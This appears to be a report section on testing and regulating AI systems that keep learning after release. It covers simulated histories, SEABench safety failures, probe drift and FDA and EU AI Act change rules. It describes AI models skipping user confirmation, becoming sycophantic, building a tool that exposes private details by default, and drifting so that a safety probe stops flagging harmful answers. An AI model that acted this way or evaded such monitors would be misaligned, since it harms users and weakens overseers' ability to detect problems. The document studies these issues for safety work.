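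Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They could write the inputs themselves, let simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, they would pause learning to measure capabilities and propensities, then resume the simulation. Each measurement would provide a training example linking an earlier state of the system, and its experiences since then, to the resulting behaviour. A forecasting model trained on these examples could then predict problems in deployed copies before they occur.

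Good test histories are hard to construct. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that many tests give the system a finished history and ask questions about it, which measures recall but usually not learning from experience. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of disclosures, the pauses between sessions and whether the user disagrees. It adds that a simulated user's distress or dependence does not show what would happen to a person. Real memories also contain chains of cause and effect that formed over months, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says developers probably can't reproduce these before release.

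Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that better simulations might not remove. One is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. If the difference between two copies doubles with every update, a difference of 0.0001% grows to about 100% after 20 updates. The five-hour system makes that many updates in about four days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten updates.

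The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose the invented assistant skips confirmation in some share of its jobs. If the share starts below half, users' objections push it towards zero. If it starts above half, each success adds a note in favour of skipping, and the share rises towards 100%. If every simulated history starts at 10%, they will all end at zero, and testers won't see the other outcome.

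A single simulated history that ends badly proves that a bad end state exists. If every simulated history ends well, a bad end state is still possible, but the developer can estimate an upper limit on how common it is. For example, if 300 independent histories all end well, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar histories end badly. Among 10,000 users, that still allows up to 100 bad outcomes. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who will look for histories that the simulation left out.

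The driving experiments provide a little evidence on whether either obstacle is serious in practice. Changing the random seed barely altered how the training methods ranked after seven updates, but changing the order of the updates altered the rankings a great deal. One group of situations badly damaged the second planner when it trained an adapter without replay. The planner's final driving score was 0.318 when that group came last and 0.776 when it came first, because later updates repaired most of the damage. To predict these results, a forecaster would have needed to know which experiences were coming and in what order.

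One proposed remedy is a contractive update rule, which makes different states more alike with each update. If each update halves the difference between two copies that receive the same data, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten updates. Such a rule can also erase the good behaviour the system had at release, unless it pulls the system towards the reference checkpoint. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest stopping adaptation before it passes the point where forecasts are reliable, and adding a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when predictions start to fail. Another option is to change what the system is rewarded for. Rewarding novelty would reveal more of the possible end states but make the path less predictable, while rewarding the avoidance of surprise would do the reverse.

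The closest trial since their proposal appeared in May 2026 is *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). Its agents worked as personal assistants in a simulated workspace. Each first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave five safety tests to each agent and to a paired agent that had never updated itself. The updating agents completed more of the test tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7%) but failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the paired agents had no safety failures. One updating agent had built a tool that hid private details only on request, instead of by default.

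The contrast of 316 to zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the updating agent would fail and its partner would pass. Across all the candidate tests, the updating agents failed 32% and their partners 24%. These rates are not typical either, because they also come from a search for failures. The comparison is still good evidence that an agent can learn unsafe habits from harmless tasks, and that testing before release would not reveal them.

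Das and colleagues tested short histories and measured safety only at the end, so they did not try the forecasting half of the proposal. Other work gives mixed evidence about forecasting. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained models to predict a reasoning model's later behavior from a single example of its reasoning, including how consistently it would answer if run again, but the reasoning model was fixed. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026), forecasts based on a network's training history had an advantage at epochs 12 and 24 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) but did worse at epoch 48 than using the current value. Evaluators can already run simulated histories to find faults, but they have no comparable evidence that anyone can forecast the safety of a system that keeps learning.

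### Checks inside the model

Tests of a model's answers can cover only a tiny part of what users might ask, so Barez suggests also checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. For example, if researchers knew which 50 features of a network produce refusals, a program could inspect them after every update and might detect damage before any answer changed. Barez acknowledges that no mature method of this kind exists.

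The nearest available tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers produce while processing text). The probe computes a score $w \cdot h$ from the activations $h$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If harmless requests score around 1 and harmful ones around 3, a threshold of 2 separates them. If further training then lowers all the scores by 1.5, harmful requests score around 1.5 and the probe no longer raises an alarm, even though the two groups are as far apart as before.

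*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model trained against a fixed probe. The probe stopped flagging harmful answers, although a newly fitted probe could still have distinguished them from harmless ones. A probe's score is therefore another measure to keep out of the training reward.

Ordinary training can also make probes unreliable. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers restored them by fitting a map between the old and new activations. This required running both versions of the model on the same inputs, but it didn't require new labels. The paper cites *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) as finding the same drift and remedy in models with 2 and 7 billion weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box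 Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a milder loss after training a 3-billion-weight model on refusals. The chance that a probe ranked a positive example above a negative one fell by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points.

Other probes last longer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes that detect harmful prompts and tested them on successors of four base models. It reports that the probes transfer even though the internal representations rotate. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used a more complex probe to predict benchmark performance. The probe was fitted early in a model's pre-training, and at the final checkpoint it still ranked a correct case above an incorrect one about 75% of the time. That probe measured ability, so the result offers little reassurance about safety.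 These studies differ in what the probe detects and how the model changed, and a developer cannot assume that a probe that worked after one update will work after the next.

Refitting the probe takes little work if it is meant to detect harmful requests, because the requests' labels stay the same and a program can run the new version on them and fit the probe again. It takes more work if the probe is meant to detect the model's own deception, because someone has to collect and label new examples of the updated model's behaviour.

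A working probe may show that the assistant recognises a request for malware, but not that it will refuse the request. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training can change how models use information that they continue to represent. Probes carried over well at the positions of the text, but only partially at the position where the answer forms. An update could therefore leave the recognition of harm intact but weaken its connection to refusal. The invented assistant's developer could use a refitted probe as an extra alarm that triggers a larger test of the answers, but should not release an update just because the probe found nothing.

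## Getting legal approval for a system that changes

An update can pass every test and still need a regulator's permission. In regulated fields, the regulator usually approves one version of a product, and a significant change needs a new approval. A developer who releases 432 updates in 90 days can't wait for a review of each one. US and European law therefore let regulators approve some changes in advance. Both sets of rules assume that a system has a stated purpose, which makes them hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

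### What a change control plan contains

In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and FDA officials stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that manufacturers don't have to submit a plan.

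In the 2024 edition, the description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the model on more data from the same kind of patient, or make it work with another brand of scanner. The device has to keep its intended use.

In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The FDA also suggests that the manufacturer explain how it will stop someone from adding malicious data, when it will roll an update back, and whether anyone will tell past patients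 if the new model would have given them meaningfully different results.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol limits the risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect needs assessing, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

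If an update misses its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, because retries make it more likely that an update passes when it should fail. An update that departs from the plan will probably need a new application. If the manufacturer releases it without one, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

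### A patient monitor that may retrain

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) may not fall more than a set margin below the original's.

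The guidance leaves the numbers open. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show, say with 95% confidence, that the new version detects more than 87%. In the test it detects 89%. If the test contained 400 episodes, the lower bound is

$$0.89 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{400}} = 0.864,$$

and the update fails. With 1,000 episodes the bound is 0.874, and the same measured sensitivity passes. The margin always refers to the original device, so small losses can't build up from one update to the next.

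In a second scenario, the retrained model keeps the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but can also predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's approved uses, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A plan therefore covers only the improvements that the manufacturer described and knew how to test.

### Automatic updates and local versions

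The plan has to specify whether the changes will be automatic, manual, or both. It also gives their expected frequency, which can range from less than once a year to continuous. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, which it also calls continuous learning, but it regards them as more complex. It encourages manufacturers to limit what the updates can do and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying.

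In all six of the guidance's example devices, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes, and none of the devices learns automatically. The guidance also gives no count of authorised plans, so it is evidence that the FDA would consider a plan for continuous learning, but not that the agency has approved one.

A plan also has to distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer explains which local conditions justify the local changes. In one example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it at different sites for patients with a particular condition. The plan covers this if the new version meets the criteria for accuracy, patient outcomes and adverse events. In a variant, the manufacturer has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in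 its protocol, so it needs a new application even though the plan lists the change.

Local versions also need more test data. Suppose 50 hospitals each have their own version, and each version needs 1,000 test cases. The manufacturer then has to find 50,000 cases, and a hospital that sees 40 suitable patients a year would take 25 years to supply its 1,000. Pooling the hospitals' data solves the shortage but doesn't test whether each version suits its own hospital.

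### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and many medical devices. Before releasing such a system, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. A system that is substantially modified legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

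Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, contains the definition in Article 3(23). A change after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

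Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that automatic adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes beforehand and assessed them during the conformity assessment. The technical documentation must describe these changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant, and it must include signed test reports. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe a change.

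CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives several borderline cases. CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. In one case, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy for different demographic groups may shift. In another, the retailer lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, which may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. Whether such changes are substantial depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but allows more updates later.

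Many small updates can also add up to a large change, even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic reassessments of their combined effect, but warns that these would raise compliance costs. The cost seems justified for a system that is updated often.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the retailer's system ranks men slightly too high, the retailer hires more men, and the system then learns from those decisions that men are better candidates. The provider could limit this by keeping the system's own recommendations out of its training data, or by having people assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the ranking. The duty may not apply to a provider who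 retrains offline, because the wording covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, but the same loop can develop with offline retraining.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 8, 2026, amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules but left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. According to CERRE, the political agreement behind it set fixed compliance dates in late 2027 or 2028. By June 2026, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but not yet its guidelines on substantial modification.

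CERRE considers it unclear whether a staged release, such as giving an updated version to 5% of an existing product's users, is research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. If it is deployment, the provider might need a new conformity assessment before it could collect the evidence that the staged release is meant to supply. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, a separate procedure allows such tests with a registered plan, official oversight and the participants' informed consent.

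### When an approved update disturbs other systems

Even a change that stays within its plan can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors.

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | A's risk rating, to treat high-risk patients more cautiously |
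| C | Warns if a patient gets worse after surgery | A's risk class, to set how easily the alarm sounds |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance that a patient will get worse |

System A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A plan approved in advance covers the update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested B and C with A's old risk ratings. C uses looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients, to spare staff unnecessary alarms, and the update changes which patients are in that group.

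This could harm patients. Suppose A used to class 300 of 1,000 elderly patients as high-risk and now classes only 200 as high-risk. The other 100 move to the looser threshold, and ten of them get worse after surgery. If C detects 90% of such cases with the tight threshold and 70% with the loose one, it now detects seven of the ten instead of nine. Two more patients get worse without a warning, even though A's predictions have improved and nobody has changed C. D may also give their beds to other patients too early.

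Deciding who should have prevented this is hard, because A's vendor may not know that C exists, and C's vendor may not know that A has changed. CERRE notes that the Act provides for written agreements between suppliers and for monitoring after release, but has few rules on how companies should notify each other of modifications. The FDA's guidance is more specific on testing, and its questions for manufacturers include whether the model needs validation alongside other equipment that its output affects. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it would make sense for vendors to announce changes in advance and for the hospital to run old and new ratings side by side before switching. A coding assistant needs similar care if other programs depend on the format or style of its output.

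### Measuring whether a model has become a new one

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. This raises the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much a model has changed. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

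They would test the original and the modified model on tasks of graded difficulty and estimate a level for each of four broad cognitive capabilities. If $C_{o,i}$ is the original's level on capability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ the altered model's, the distance between them is

$$d = \sum_{i} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|.$$

Suppose one update raises a capability from 3.0 to 3.2 and the next raises another from 4.0 to 4.1. The distance from the original system is 0.3, the sum of the two changes. A measure that counted only the largest change would give 0.2. The distance equals the sum of the individual steps whenever successive updates don't reverse each other, so it is useful for tracking frequent updates. If each of 432 updates raised one capability by 0.005, no single update would attract attention, but the total distance would be 2.16. A regulator could use this total to decide when many small updates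 need a joint review.

The researchers also consider comparing the models' answers to individual questions, using an existing measure that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models would then agree on about 65% of the questions ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$). If the two versions agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.71. The update has changed a tenth of the answers, although the model's average score and possibly its whole capability profile are the same as before.

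Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for this legal question, because general-purpose models do many tasks and individual answers depend heavily on which tests one chooses. They set no threshold for either measure because they consider that a policy decision. They also discuss indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation or data in an update, but first want experiments to test whether these predict changes in behaviour. That caution is sensible, because the tiny weight edits described earlier greatly changed what models could do.

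The preferred measure's main weakness for safety is that it covers what a model can do but not what it tends to do. If the invented assistant's compliance with harmful requests rises from 1% to 3% while its skills stay the same, the distance is zero. The researchers recognise that such a change can affect a model's risk and suggest adding a profile of its tendencies, but leave this to future work. The measure also applies to the model alone. The researchers don't count stored memories as changes to a model, because memories alter only the input it receives. An assistant that learned entirely through notes could therefore change a great deal without becoming a new model. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are wider because they cover the whole system.

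### Whether these rules suit general-purpose models

The patient monitor has one task and its plan needs only two main measures, but nobody can describe a general-purpose assistant so briefly. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't transfer directly to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose. These models also usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved starting point to compare a change with.

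Such a system can become high-risk without any technical change. The Act lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use, but not helping programmers write code. If an employer adapted the invented assistant to rate its programmers, the employer could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. Gradual changes in use are harder to classify. CERRE describes staff who first use a general assistant to summarise CVs and later have it compare candidates systematically. It also considers an agent that takes on a high-risk task by itself while pursuing a broader goal, a case to which the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited.

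The effects of learning are also hard to describe in advance. A provider can plan to improve an assistant's Rust code, but could hardly have listed the spread of goblin references through ChatGPT's answers or the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding in advance how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. If Article 43(4) requires that kind of forecast, few providers of large neural networks could honestly use the exception.

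The FDA's approach suggests a less demanding interpretation of "pre-determined" change. The patient monitor's manufacturer commits to limits, to a test that checks them, and to withholding any update that fails, but it doesn't have to predict what retraining will do. A European provider could similarly define the permitted range of performance and test each update before release. It is still uncertain whether regulators will accept such updates as pre-determined, and they may decide differently for updates that take effect before anyone tests them.

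Testing every version against the first would work for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model, such as a tool that only drafts discharge letters for one hospital, because its provider could list the serious errors and collect test cases for them. For the general-purpose model itself, the tests would cover only the harms that someone had thought to include. A regulator could still require the developer to keep a fixed reference version, report how far the model has changed from it in total, and hold back updates that fail the tests. But the regulator would then be approving the developer's procedure, without assurance about everything the updated model might do.
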